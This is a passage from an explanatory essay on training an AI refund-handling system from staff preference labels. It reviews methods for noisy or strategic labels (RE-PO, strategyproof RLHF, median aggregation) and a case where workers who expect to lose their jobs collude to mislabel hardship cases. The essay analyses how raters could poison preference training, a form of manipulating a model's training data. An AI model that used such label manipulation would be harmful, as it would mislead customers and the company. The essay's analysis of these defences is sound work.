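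Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine Dawid and Skene's idea with the training itself. They use the model's own predictions to judge each label, and use those judgements to estimate how reliable each rater is. Suppose a worker with an estimated reliability of 90% chooses the refusal, and the model gives the refusal a probability of 30%. The chance that the label is right is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

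If the model gave the refusal a probability of only 5%, the chance would fall to 32%, and training would push mostly towards the exception. The worker's reliability would then fall, reducing the weight of their other labels.

On the 227-rater dataset that Huang and colleagues also used, this raised a model's win rate against a reference model from 39.3% to 44.4%. On another dataset, with no added flips, the win rate was 42.9% for ordinary DPO, 46.2% for RE-PO and 35.4% for Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. Modelling individual labels seems to work better than assuming one error rate, at least for ordinary noise.

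Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could fail if the model starts out badly wrong, because it could then become confident in incorrect labels. Unwritten company practice creates this problem on a small scale. A general language model may have been trained on thousands of refund policies, but it has no information about how this company treats a customer who was in hospital. If the model predicts a refusal, it will treat the honest worker's exception as a suspicious label.

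Huang and colleagues instead give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Ordinary DPO counts a 3–2 vote as much as a 5–0 vote. Their method raised one model's win rate on a set of difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. It also classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and left them out of training. For the refund company, many of the discarded pairs would be close calls about hardship, which are the cases it most wants the system to learn.

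*PORT* (2026) instead uses a separate reward model to score both answers in each pair, and leaves out of training the pairs in which the preferred answer scores lower than the other or only slightly higher. This also depends on the reward model already scoring the right answer higher. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid judging individual labels by using loss functions that keep the ranking of answers correct despite noise, even if the scores are inaccurate. But if most labels favour the wrong answer, no loss function can recover the right ranking without other evidence that they are wrong.

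### Making misreporting pointless

The methods described so far treat false labels as errors to remove. Another approach is to design the training so that raters gain nothing from false labels. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who want different behavior from the finished system. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report.

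Methods that add up raters' preferences usually fail this test. Suppose one worker cares only about brevity and a colleague cares only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while reply B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both workers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first worker can pretend, when labeling replies, to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. A's total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins and the first worker gets the shorter reply.

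One strategic rater can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a group in which one rater slightly prefers B and everyone else wants A. B also has a feature nobody cares about, such as a long legal notice. By pretending to care enormously about the notice, that rater can get the model trained to produce B, which is almost worthless to the rest of the group. This is a worst case, in which one rater can express a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A company could limit the damage by capping each rater's influence.

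Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction. For a team of 20, that is 5%. The proof uses a theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that with three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or allow at most two of the outcomes ever to win.

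A rule that always follows one worker can serve the others very badly. Suppose that worker likes A very slightly more than B, while the other 19 love B and get nothing from A. The rule chooses A, although B would have pleased everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters only a little to gain by misreporting. It has four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's labels how much they value each feature of a reply.
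2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate, since the labels are noisy.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, so that half of them value it more and half less.
4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five workers value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average and the median are both 3. If the last worker claims 50, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. That worker can move the median only by claiming a value below 3, which would move it further from their true value of 5.

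With d features and n labels from each rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many labels would halve it. The system also gets closer to the best one for the whole group as the number of raters and labels grows. But part of the error grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater has to provide about four times as many labels to keep that part from growing.

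These are mathematical guarantees rather than results from tests with real raters, and they depend on strong assumptions. One is that the system can change each feature of its replies without affecting the others, but a refund system can't become more generous without raising its costs. Each rater's labels also have to cover the full range of ways the system might behave, so a worker who sees 11 hardship cases a month might not provide enough labels.

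Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the company already has raters' reported preferences and ask how to combine them. They show that two simple rules are strategyproof in their model. The company can hold a separate vote on each request, so that nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, or it can pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. Picking at random is fair in advance, but a company is unlikely to choose something like its refund policy that way.

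### When all the raters want the same thing

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters disagree about how the system should behave, and their method stops one rater from gaining at the others' expense. They also assume that the raters represent the people whose preferences the system should follow. Neither assumption fits a refund team whose members all expect to lose their jobs. They may all benefit if the system handles hardship requests badly, and the customers are not among the raters.

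A strategyproof method gives such a team what it wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues require their rules to be unanimous, which means that if all raters have the same preferences, the system follows them. If all 20 workers prefer a system that wrongly refuses hardship requests, they can mark the refusals as better without misreporting their preferences. The method prevents raters from lying about what they want, but the company still doesn't learn what is right for the customer.

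Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee becomes slightly stronger when all raters have the same preferences, because the median then equals the average. When the raters are workers whose jobs the system is meant to replace, this would bring the system closer to what they want and further from what customers need.

A large minority with a shared interest can also move the median a long way, even though a single wild exaggeration has little effect on it. Suppose the company asks how many days after the deadline it should still accept a hardship request. Twelve workers give honest answers of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 days, with a median and average of 32.5. The other eight answer zero because they want the system to keep failing. The median of all 20 answers is 12.5 days. The average falls only to 19.5, because nobody can answer less than zero.

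These methods also can't supply knowledge that nobody provided. If only two workers know how the company treats bereaved customers and both withhold it, all 20 may label those cases according to the written policy. Dawid and Skene's method would then rate every worker as highly reliable and the labels as almost certainly right. If the two workers label the cases correctly instead, the other 18 will outvote them, and the method will lower their reliability scores because they disagreed with the majority.

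The company can reduce this second risk by asking workers which kinds of case they know best and comparing experts only with other experts. But if two experts disagree, it still needs someone else to decide between them.

### Raters without a stake, and measured outcomes

An outside reference point for checking the team's corrections has to come from someone who knows the answer and doesn't share the team's interest, or from what happened to the customers. These sources differ in cost and in how much they reveal about this particular company.

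| Source | Main cost | Local knowledge it is likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Retired members of the team | Hourly pay and secure access to customer records | Products and practices introduced since they left |
| Experts from firms the system won't affect | Hourly pay and training in the company's policy | Most unwritten practices |
| Managers | Time away from other work | Exceptions that workers never reported to them |
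| Measured outcomes | Months of waiting and some mistakes with real customers | The reason why a decision was right or wrong |

Retired workers are probably the best check on old unwritten practices, though they may still be loyal to former colleagues, which could bias them. Recently laid-off workers are a worse choice because they may resent the system, even though they have no job left to protect. If retired and current workers disagree, the practice may also have changed, so the company should check the date of the policy before it blames anyone.

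Experts from other firms know the trade but not this company's unwritten practices. They may also have a stake in the outcome. If the developer plans to sell the system to other retailers, support workers there are in much the same position as the refund team.

Outside raters cost little if the company uses them only as an anchor. If three raters each spent five minutes on each of 100 hardship cases, they would work 25 hours in total. At $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor paid its contractors in January, this would cost $2,150, and labelling 1,000 cases would cost $21,500. By comparison, a completion bonus of $8,000 for each of the 20 workers would cost $160,000. But the bonus might persuade the two experts to explain how the company treats bereaved customers, which the outsiders couldn't do.

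Outcomes such as complaints and successful appeals don't depend on any rater's opinion, and they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But they take time to collect. Suppose 5% of hardship customers complain when a person handles their case and 10% when the system does. The company would need about 430 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 11 hardship requests a day, this would take about two and a half months.

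Training on outcomes can also introduce errors. Customers rarely complain about a refund they didn't deserve, so a system trained to minimise complaints would approve almost every refund. A customer who is unfairly refused may also give up without complaining. The company could contact a random sample of refused customers and have someone with no stake in the decision review their cases.

A sensible arrangement would use the team's corrections for routine refunds, where labels are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Retired workers could label enough hardship cases to show which group of current workers is reliable, and complaints could show where the system still fails. If only two current workers understand a practice, the company can offer them better terms for explaining it, or keep sending the customers it affects to a person.
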